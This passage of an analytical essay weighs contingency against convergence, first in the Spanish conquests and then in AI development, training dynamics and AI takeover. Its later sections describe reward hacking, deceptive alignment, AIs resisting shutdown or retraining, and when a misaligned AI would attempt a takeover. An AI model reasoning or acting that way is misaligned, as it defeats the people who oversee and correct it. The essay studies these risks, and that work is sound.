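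Other regions show how much the European advantage depended on local conditions. In *Power over Peoples* (2010), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that a technology that brings victory in one environment may be of little use in another. Horses helped the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru, but Indigenous riders on the Argentine pampas and the North American plains used them to hold off settlers for generations. Disease killed the European invaders in tropical Africa.

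The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans were not generally stronger militarily than the large states of Asia and Africa before the eighteenth century. The Portuguese did well at sea partly because most land empires cared little about the sea, and they often survived by deferring to local rulers. Chinese fleets beat them in 1521 and 1522, and Omani forces took Mombasa from them in 1698. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its competitors. His career is good evidence that a small force can take and hold ports, but he did not topple an empire like that of the Aztecs or Incas.

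### Would someone else have done it?

Luck alone is a poor explanation for two such conquests within about a decade. If each of 20 expeditions had a 1% chance of toppling an empire, the chance of two or more successes would be less than 2%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 61%. This calculation treats the expeditions as independent, which they weren't, because Pizarro learned from Cortés. The Spaniards must have had some repeatable advantage, even if it worked only against certain kinds of state.

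A repeatable advantage doesn't make any particular expedition likely to win. Cortés came close to disaster at least four times, in Tlaxcala, against Narváez, while fleeing Tenochtitlan, and during the siege, when Aztec warriors briefly seized him. If he had a 70% chance of getting through each crisis, his chance of surviving all four would have been 24%. But if five expeditions had each had a 24% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would have been 75%, and with ten expeditions, 94%.

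These percentages are only illustrations, and the real ones are hard to estimate. Nearly all the eyewitness accounts come from Spaniards who wanted rewards from the Crown and so had reason to exaggerate the danger. Later expeditions might also have had worse odds than Cortés, because the defenders would by then have captured weapons and learned to fight cavalry.

If Cortés had failed, other Spaniards would almost certainly have tried. The governor of Cuba sent expeditions towards Mexico in 1517, 1518, 1519 and 1520, although the last was a response to Cortés. Smallpox had reached the Caribbean by the end of 1518 and would probably have crossed to the mainland soon, whoever carried it. Tlaxcala would still have been at war with the Aztecs. A forecaster who knew all this in 1519 could reasonably have expected some Spanish-led coalition to take Tenochtitlan within a few decades, but should have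 thought Cortés himself more likely to fail than succeed.

The case is weaker for Peru. Spain had a base in Panama and could keep sending men. But Pizarro arrived just as a civil war was ending, and Manco nearly expelled the Spaniards even after they had held Cusco for more than two years. If Atahualpa had stayed with his army on 16 November 1532, Pizarro's men would probably have died at Cajamarca. The next expedition might have faced a reunited empire whose soldiers had already seen horses.

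## Is early AI development contingent or convergent?

If Cortés had died in Tlaxcala, another Spaniard would probably have taken Tenochtitlan, but later and with different allies. In AI, accidents may likewise have affected some outcomes more than others. These include the design of today's models, when AI reaches a given ability, the goals a model picks up in training, and the rules governments write.

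### Chips and designs

Nearly every leading language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, and training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called parameters. Most earlier networks for language read a text one word at a time, so each step could start only after the previous one finished. In training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once. This suits graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games and which do thousands of multiplications simultaneously.

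In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the chips and software that happen to exist, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for years.

Neural networks were out of favor for a long time. Researchers knew how to train them by the mid-1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for anyone to see what large networks could do. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

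Suppose a rival to the transformer needs only half as much arithmetic to reach the same quality, but existing chips run it at a third of the speed. It then takes 50% longer to train than a transformer, so its inventors will probably give up on it, even though it would train in half the transformer's time on chips designed for it.

The hardware lottery has increasing returns. Once most researchers use transformers, chipmakers design for them, programmers write software for them, and engineers learn what to do when a training run goes wrong. This makes the next transformer cheaper. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of adding one word after another. Developers might neglect text diffusion because their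 chips suit transformers better, even if it would be better in the long run. But the lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that existing machines can run.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, and recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available to give manufacturers a reason to make them. This is good advice for anyone with a promising rival design, but it does little to weaken the case for lock-in. If manufacturers build chips for the dominant idea and researchers pursue ideas that suit those chips, the feedback is stronger than if the influence ran in only one direction.

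### Would another design have done as well?

Lock-in on the transformer matters less if other designs would have reached the same abilities. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, error falls as a power of the amount of training data. Better designs lowered the whole curve but didn't seem to make it steeper.

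Suppose the same is true of computing power, and error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing used in training. A design with 5% more error than its rival can then match it by using about 2.7 times as much computing (1.05^20). If developers quadruple their computing every year, the worse design reaches any given error level about eight months later than the better one would have.

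Some designs differ by more than a constant factor. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that an older kind of network predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as a transformer, but did worse on later words. Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten designs in 2022 and found that the best one changed with the size of the model. A laboratory that tests designs only on small models can therefore discard one that would have worked best at a larger scale.

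In one later test, in 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained a transformer and rival designs under closely matched conditions, each with 8 billion parameters. A model using Mamba-2, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word, matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying from the text and learning from examples in its instructions. A hybrid, in which only 7% of the layers looked back at earlier words, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

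Two tests from 2025 suggest that less conventional language models can match or outperform conventional ones. The developers of LLaDA, a text-diffusion model, compared it with conventional models they had trained on the same data and got similar results on six tasks. Moonshot gave identical training to a hybrid called Kimi Linear and a more conventional model. The hybrid scored higher and produced text up to six times as fast when it had to keep track of a million words or word fragments.

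So there were probably several routes to roughly today's abilities. But these rivals all ran on chips that already suited transformers, and Mamba-2 was reworked from an earlier version to use the operations those chips do fastest. A design that needs a different kind of chip wouldn't do well enough to enter such a test. The rivals are also closely related to the transformer. The hybrids keep some of its layers, and LLaDA is a transformer with a different training task. A large network trained on a lot of text looks like a convergent outcome, but the exact arrangement of its layers does not.

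Rival laboratories also tend to find the same methods at about the same time. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a model that reasoned at length before answering. Both had trained their models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without the more elaborate search methods that many researchers had expected to need. OpenAI had given them a starting point four months earlier, when it released a model of this kind and said that it used reinforcement learning. But OpenAI had kept the details secret, and the two companies still worked out similar methods within months.

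### Do different models learn the same things?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close together in one model were also close together in the other. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the best agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers left open whether that counts as high.

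Different models may also develop similar representations because most developers train on much the same web pages.

A more controlled comparison keeps the task fixed and changes only how a network learns it. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, describes networks trained in two ways on each of three simple tasks: recognising the phases of a model magnet, adding on a clock face, and reading handwritten digits. In steady learning, performance on training examples and new examples improves together. In grokking, a network first does well only on its training examples, and learns to handle new ones after much more training. The networks ended up with the same features but stored them differently. How they learned hardly mattered for a forecaster who only wants to know what a network can do.

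### Can one developer change the date?

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives safety and security concerns as the reason. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compares the result with two versions of a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build better ones. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

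| Change | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| New models wait 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

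Only about 5 to 7% of the six-week delay carries through to the date of dangerous capabilities, mainly assuming that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods and data during the delay, so the later run starts from a better position. A waiting period delays that date more because it applies to one model after another, so each model is available later to help develop the next.

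Both waiting-period estimates assume the rule stays in force for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. For the longer one, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which he calls generous. He also thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and there is no record of past delays to test the model against. I trust the ranking of the three measures more than any of the numbers.

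Competition also limits what one developer can do. Suppose several equally capable developers each reach some ability at a random time within the same year. With n developers, the first one gets there after 12/(n + 1) months on average. If one of five developers gives up, that average rises from two months to 2.4, a delay of about 12 days. If one of two gives up, it rises from four months to six.

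AI developers copy each other and respond to each other's products, so a leader's delay can hold up its followers, and a single release can make the others hurry. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't offer the public a chatbot until March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If OpenAI had been equally cautious, the surge of investment that followed ChatGPT might have started later, though it is hard to say by how much.

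Joint decisions could move the date much further. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a whole jurisdiction build AI above a given level of ability. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. A large event, such as a war that closed Taiwan's chip factories, could also delay AI by years.

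### Why it matters how training reaches its result

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody writes the model's goals into it directly, so its goals depend on what these stages happen to produce.

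*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly alter how the finished model behaves in unfamiliar situations. The order in which the model learns things then matters, and a well-chosen early intervention can have a large effect. If path dependence is low, training leads to much the same result regardless of such details, so early interventions achieve little. Hebbar and Hubinger add that laboratories would then differ less in whether their models turn out as intended.

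Suppose five laboratories each train a model, and each model has a 20% chance of ending up with the wrong goals. If accidents in each training run determine the outcome independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one model goes wrong, but only a 0.03% chance that all five do. If training always leads to the same goals, and the 20% reflects only our uncertainty about what they are, both chances are 20%. Convergent development is therefore safer if one bad model is enough to cause a disaster, but more dangerous if good models could contain a bad one.

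Developers can't easily check which result they got. A deceptively aligned model pursues a goal other than the intended one, but behaves well in training because it expects this to serve its own goal later. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* explains that developers can't identify such a model from its behaviour alone. They also need to know which of the many models that fit the training data training tends to produce.

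### Training the same model again

Training runs, unlike wars, can be repeated with a different random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting parameters and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues pretrained language models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each size. The fifty runs mostly developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. Even the largest models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

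Models with similar scores on one test can differ widely on another. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an earlier Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples, but the order of the examples and the initial random parameters in the last layer varied. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers then tested pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and the object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

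The most extreme divergence comes from an experiment in which almost nothing kept the runs from diverging. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a 2-billion-parameter model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, for each of its answers. The questions were mostly about the model itself and moral dilemmas. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, with 30 runs for each of two ways of asking for the reward.

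In what Zhong calls a toy project, every training run ended somewhat differently. Before training, the model always identified itself correctly and denied having feelings. After training, some models claimed human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and another gave itself top marks by writing that its answer deserved them. One identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. The claims about feelings are less striking than they look, because many of the trained models said yes to almost any question. The project is also a poor guide to ordinary training, where an outside reward pushes different runs towards the same behaviour.

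Comparing training runs that use different random seeds tests only one source of contingency. Even if nearly all seeds lead to the same kind of model, a simple deliberate change, such as an extra penalty during the first hundred steps, might lead to a different kind. A laboratory that finds no difference between seeds has therefore learned little about how different decisions would have changed the model.

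### How an early habit spreads

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows how reinforcement learning can amplify small differences. Geodesic, a research group, imagined a model that chooses among a few behaviours. At each step, training pushes a behaviour up in proportion to

p × (r − r̄),

where p is how often the model shows the behaviour, r is the reward it earns, and r̄ is the model's current average reward. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the more common one gets the bigger push, because the model tries it more often. It then becomes more common still. An urn with a feedback exponent of 2 behaves similarly, since there too the difference between two options' growth rates is proportional to the difference in their size.

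When the two behaviours start out equally likely, chance determines which one the model tries more. In Geodesic's simulations, these runs ended with widely varying mixtures of the two. The mixtures varied less when each update was small and drew on more attempts.

If the rewards differ, the better-rewarded behaviour wins eventually, but the other may lead for a long time. Suppose that honest work on a task earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earns 1 and failure earns 0:

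| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model works honestly, cheats, fails | 20%, 2%, 78% | 98%, 2%, 0% |
| Average reward | 0.18 | 0.804 |
| Push on honest work | +0.124 | −0.004 |
| Push on cheating | +0.016 | +0.004 |

Early in training, honest work increases much faster than cheating because the model does it ten times as often. Once failures have disappeared, honest work scores slightly below average, and cheating slowly replaces it. Whether the finished model cheats therefore depends partly on when the developer stops training.

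The same feedback can act on a model's motives. In another of Geodesic's simulations, one motive leads the model to do the task well everywhere, and a second does so only in training. Both earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start tends to take over. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two motives looked identical throughout training but behaved differently afterwards. As with Pólya's urn and the biased coin, watching the process doesn't reveal which kind it is. Geodesic stresses that this doesn't prove that large language models work the same way.

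A behaviour can also spread without earning anything itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrowed the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe this. For a trait that one can read off a model's answers, the equation says that

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and s.

Here ω is the factor by which an update changes the probability of an answer, and s is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of answers show a trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other answers by 0.95. The covariance of ω and s is 0.04, so the share of answers with the trait rises from 20% to 24%. The increase is the same whether the trait caused the reward or merely accompanied something that did.

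Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. If the hints in training were right at least half the time, the finished model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. Following such hints beats guessing among four options, which is right only a quarter of the time, and this is presumably how the habit spread. Each condition had only three seeds, so the experiment is better evidence of the average course of a trait than of how much runs differ.

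In a simpler simulation, the researchers found that a trait cannot spread if no answer shows it at the start, so the earlier stages of training limit what reinforcement learning can amplify. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports this with data from 318 training runs. The model's developers predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common each behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning and how much reward it earned compared with the alternatives. This worked better than using the starting frequency alone, because some behaviours became much more or less common during reinforcement learning.

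If such forecasts hold up, much of what training produces depends on its history but is still predictable. A developer who measures the starting frequencies of behaviours can roughly predict how the model will turn out, just as a nineteenth-century forecaster could predict the gauge of a new railway from the lines around it. But this works only for behaviours that somebody has thought to measure, so it would miss a hidden motive.

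### Varied training and general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, meaning that the model works out what will score well and does that, whatever the task.

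Geodesic's formula suggests one reason. Suppose there are n training environments, each with its own trick that the model uses 10% of the time, and one general strategy that the model uses 0.1% of the time in every environment. The tricks and the general strategy all earn the same reward. Each trick is used in only one environment, so training reinforces it in proportion to 10%/n, while it reinforces the general strategy in proportion to 0.1%. The tricks therefore pull further ahead when there are ten environments, but the general strategy starts to gain on them when there are more than 100.

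The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar trade-off. Even if reward-seeking is rarer at the start, enough extra variety can still make it dominant. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

Varied training may make the result more convergent, because it can lead to the same general strategy from a wide range of starting points. This is a problem if developers don't want that strategy. A laboratory that trains a model on thousands of tasks might get a reward-seeker nearly every time, whereas training on a few narrow tasks might produce an honest model or a cheating one by luck.

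### Rules that outlive their origins

Early choices can also persist in law. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That was above the estimated training compute of every model then available. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's September 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold and the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations".

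The European Union also chose computing power for its AI Act, but set its main threshold at 10^25. If developers use four to five times as much computing each year, models reach the European threshold about a year and a half before the American one. Regulators would probably have chosen some computing threshold anyway, because they can apply it before anyone has tested the model, but the specific number looks much more accidental.

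Lock-in is weak here because a legislature can change a number far more easily than millions of typists can learn a new keyboard. California's law also provides for a yearly review of its definitions. Still, everyone starts from the first number, and people who want a different one have to argue for it.

Waiting periods may be the next example of path dependence. Lifland reports that Anthropic will experiment with 14 days, while Amodei suggests that the law should begin with 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project wants a longer period. If the first statute includes one of these figures, later laws may well copy it.

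### How contingent is each layer?

| Layer | Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large networks that learn from large amounts of data | Convergent | High |
| The exact design | Contingent, probably with a modest effect on abilities | Moderate |
| The date, if one of several close rivals delays | Convergent to within weeks | Moderate |
| The date, if governments act together | Contingent, possibly by years | Moderate |
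| What a model can do after training | Mostly convergent | Moderate to high |
| How it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and why | Contingent on earlier training, and sometimes on chance | Low |
| The kind of rule | Fairly convergent | Low |
| The numbers in the rule | Contingent but easy to change | Moderate |

To better judge whether a large model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on chance, a developer could repeat its reinforcement learning several times from the same starting point. The developer could then compare the finished models on tasks unlike any they had trained on, as McCoy did with 100 copies of BERT. If the models all behaved alike, the developer should repeat the experiment with different earlier training before concluding that the result was inevitable.

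## Would a conflict between AI and humanity turn on small events?

Suppose accidents in training leave an AI with goals its developers didn't intend, and it later comes into conflict with people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that luck would not decide who wins. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, replaces Kasparov with the chess program Stockfish 17 and extends the example to AIs that act in the real world. According to the page, as such an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but we can be more confident that it will get what it wants.

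The book's story about an AI called Sable is an example, not a forecast. Other versions "all lead to the same place", according to a passage that the AI researcher Max Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. The same sentence includes the condition "if a story like this one is allowed to begin". So Yudkowsky and Soares think the same side would win however the conflict unfolded, but that people can still prevent it, and they wrote the book to persuade them to.

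Their prediction about the winner needs four premises:

1. The AI is far more capable than the people opposing it.
2. It is more capable at the things that decide conflicts.
3. It can choose when to act.
4. No early accident can put humans permanently ahead.

### The first AI able to try

Chess ratings show how the size of a gap turns into odds. If one player's rating is d points lower than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

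1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives ratings of 2,853 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, and about 3,549 for the chess program Stockfish 14. Carlsen's expected score against the program is therefore about 1.8%. If the gap were only 50 points, the weaker player's expected score would be 43%.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier doubts that the first dangerous AI will be as far ahead of people as Stockfish is at chess. She argues that the book's certainty is justified only if AI ability jumps suddenly. If progress is continuous, people will deal with many weaker systems first and can learn from them. She later added, in the discussion of Harms's essay, that AIs could surpass human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over. What happens in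 that range depends on how people respond, alone or with the help of other AIs.

The philosopher William MacAskill also expects a smaller jump than Yudkowsky does. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he guesses that once AI does all AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He gives much larger jumps a 10% to 20% chance.

Harms replies that the argument doesn't need a jump. Sable can't improve itself much until after humans have lost, which he says the authors chose deliberately. He accepts that people would learn from weaker AIs, but thinks they would still get only one try at the real problem. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid. Earlier spaceflights would help, but if the one mission failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

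Harms is right that steady progress eventually produces a large gap unless somebody stops it, but Collier's objection is about the time before then. The first premise is much more likely to hold for some later AI than for the first one able to try, and an early attempt could change what people allow anyone to build afterwards.

### Brains against resources

Humans start with nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons. In chess, extra material can outweigh superhuman skill. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 when it played every game without one of its knights. Programs trained to play a piece down have since done much better against grandmasters, so skill can now overcome a larger handicap.

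A program can win without being better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position that a human can easily see is a draw, but that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White. Stockfish still beats everyone because its opponents can rarely steer a game into a position it misjudges.

Collier thinks that taking over the world, unlike chess, would involve many problems that intelligence alone doesn't solve, such as experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is, so no level of intelligence guarantees success. Harms had defined the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier answered that such a system could take over by definition, and that the open question is whether every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI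 Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar complaint about how the book uses the word "intelligence". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) counts whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of the three.

Collier has the better logical argument in this exchange. Defining the AI as strong enough makes the second premise true, but then nobody knows when or whether such an AI will exist.

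A better reply to the objection about resources is that people may give them to an AI. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, people hand control to AIs that seem trustworthy, and all goes well until the AIs have enough physical power that they no longer need humans. The Spaniards in Peru likewise governed through Atahualpa before they were strong enough to defeat his army. Human control of resources is a large advantage today, but it shrinks as people let AI run more factories, weapons and computer networks.

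### Waiting for the right moment

An AI that can wait until it is sure to win will act only when its advantage over people is large, so the contest will not be close. In the book's scenario, thousands of superhuman AIs wait for a day they have calculated. If the third premise holds, this patience makes the first easier to defend.

But an AI may face a deadline, because developers replace their models every few months and a new model may have different goals. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning a conflict now and would have a 90% chance in a year, but only if its developers haven't replaced or retrained it by then. If there is an 85% chance that they will, its chance of winning by waiting is 0.15 × 0.9, or 13.5%. It does better by acting now, although it will probably fail.

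The calculation changes if the AI can pass its goals on to its successor, since it then loses little by being replaced. It also changes if the AI can make a deal with its developers or cares about what happens to it after a failed attempt. How patient the first dangerous AI would be therefore depends on its goals and situation, both of which may be accidental.

### Whom does the feedback favour?

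AI benefits from strong increasing returns. A human expert takes years to train, while a developer can copy an AI for the cost of the computers it runs on. Holden Karnofsky estimated in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies could earn money to rent more computers, or break into other people's, and run more copies on them. The growth stops when the AI runs out of computers it can reach, or when people notice and start switching them off.

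On the human side, alarm can reinforce itself. A failed AI takeover might frighten governments into adopting rules that make the next attempt harder and increase support for stricter rules. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and within four years the country had closed its last reactors. But France kept building reactors, and a ban on dangerous AI in only one country would do little.

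In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether major alarming events will happen. They expect any such event to involve a fairly weak AI, so people might conclude that they need better AI for defence. Their main example of a poor response to a shock is COVID-19, since the possibility that it came from a laboratory did not end research that makes viruses more dangerous. They also cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock mostly helps people who have a plan ready.

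*Warning shots for AI existential risk: will society answer* (2026) lists eight conditions for an event to produce effective action. The event must happen, come early enough, and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable policy must be available. The essay considers pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and concludes that quite possibly no event will meet all the conditions that matter.

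If each of the eight conditions had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, a given event would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. With ten such events, the chance that at least one met them all would be 84%. The conditions aren't independent, and people may get used to bad news, so the true chance could be well below 84%. The essay and the book's website both argue for stopping AI development now, which gives their authors a reason to stress how warnings fail.

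What matters most is how each failed attempt changes the next one. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of success:

| Risk after each failed attempt | Humans still in control after 4 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Halves, because people learn and react | 82% | 81% |
| Stays at 10% | 66% | 12% |
| Doubles, because the next AI is stronger | 9% | 0% |

The AI side has to win only once, while stopping one attempt doesn't prevent the next. In Arthur's race between two technologies, either side could lock in a win. In a conflict with AI, humans can lock in a win only if they make later attempts much less likely to succeed, or stop building systems that could try.

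The fourth premise is weakest here. No early accident would by itself put humans permanently ahead, but a clumsy, failed attempt by an AI could start the feedback that does. Whether that attempt happens early enough, and in a country that matters to the outcome, may well depend on luck.

### Several AIs with different goals

Rival AIs might hold each other in check. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, contrasts a world dominated by one AI with a fairly stable balance in which many AIs both compete and cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be several AIs of similar ability, but think this wouldn't help. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare relying on rivalry between AIs to a few children with a treasure governing a city of sociopaths by keeping its factions at odds. The factions have a reason to cooperate once they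 can take the treasure and divide it.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a case. The leading American company has two rivals only one month behind it, and its misaligned AI resists being shut down. The AI secretly allies with a Chinese model, while a rival company's more trustworthy AI helps people investigate it. According to one reader's summary, the settlement gives the two misaligned AIs a combined share of up to three quarters of the resources in space, and human institutions distribute the rest.

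That story is invented, but it shows how far competition between AIs could help people. Rivalry alone only affects how the AIs divide things among themselves. Cortés and Narváez fought each other in Mexico, and the Aztecs still lost. People gain much more if at least one powerful AI is really on their side. This is more likely if a model's goals depend on accidents in its training run than if training always produces the same goals.

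### Losing control without a battle

People could also lose control without any AI planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century. If AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose that reason to serve people. A company or country that keeps people in charge anyway may lose out to competitors that don't.

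The change could be pleasant for a long time. Suppose AI-run businesses that nobody really directs make up 5% of an economy and grow by 20% a year, while the part that serves human wishes grows by 2%. The AI-run part is as large as the rest after 18 years and makes up 90% of the economy after about 32. By then the part that serves human wishes is also 87% larger than it was at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford what they need.

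Kulveit and colleagues add a feedback loop that this calculation leaves out. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government, but it no longer depends on them. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

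Lock-in can happen without a battle. Human police and soldiers can refuse orders, and human workers can threaten a government with a general strike. Once machines do their work, citizens may still vote but can't enforce the result. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of power effectively irreversible.

No single accident seems likely to decide this process, because the same pressures act on every company and government at once. That makes it look more convergent than a sudden conflict. It also has no moment that could shock people into acting. But the argument depends on incentives, and nobody has measured how strong they would be against determined voters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. If millions of people lost their jobs while governments still needed their taxes and cooperation,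 they might well interrupt that progress. As with a subsidy in Arthur's race, protecting people's influence would be much easier early than late.

### One decision, two endings

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, makes the outcome depend on one decision. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is deceiving the company and training its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the evidence is speculative and China is only months behind, so the decision-makers must choose between slowing down and racing ahead. If they race, AI eventually takes over. If they slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people keep control, although a small committee holds much of it.

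The AI Futures Project wrote the first ending without aiming for a particular result. It then added the second, starting from roughly the same premises, to show a more hopeful outcome. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, but the fork itself is an assumption. The two endings aren't necessarily equally likely, and their existence doesn't show that one decision would matter so much in reality. Harms considers the slowdown ending unrealistic, and if he is right, slowing down might only postpone the loss.

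Collier prefers this kind of story to the book's because humanity fails in it for ordinary human reasons and could have succeeded. But the disagreement is only about what happens before the decision. In the race ending, nothing people do changes the result once the AIs have enough power, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. The scenario with two close rivals starts from the same year but changes two main assumptions and reaches a third ending, so even within this group's own scenarios, the result is sensitive to early conditions.

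### Whether, when and with which AI

Someone can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about who would win and still disagree about how great the danger is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a far more capable AI ever turns against humanity. The overall risk is 9.9% if the AI would then win 99% of the time, and 8% if it would win only 80% of the time. If the chance of conflict is 40% instead, the risk is four times as high in either case.

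MacAskill considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%, and his own estimates are towards the lower end of that range. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to general readers, although its thesis did not persuade him. Both can hold these views without believing that people would do well against a vastly superior opponent.

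The review on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, objects that unforeseeable events badly weaken the authors' case. This is a good objection to a confident forecast that everyone will die, but a weaker one to the claim about who would win if the gap between AI and humanity were huge. Unforeseeable events matter to that claim mainly if they could shrink the gap.

A conflict may never start, even if AIs have goals of their own. In *AI rights for human safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs some economic rights, so that they can gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. One reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. If so, the proposal might prevent a war but lead to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

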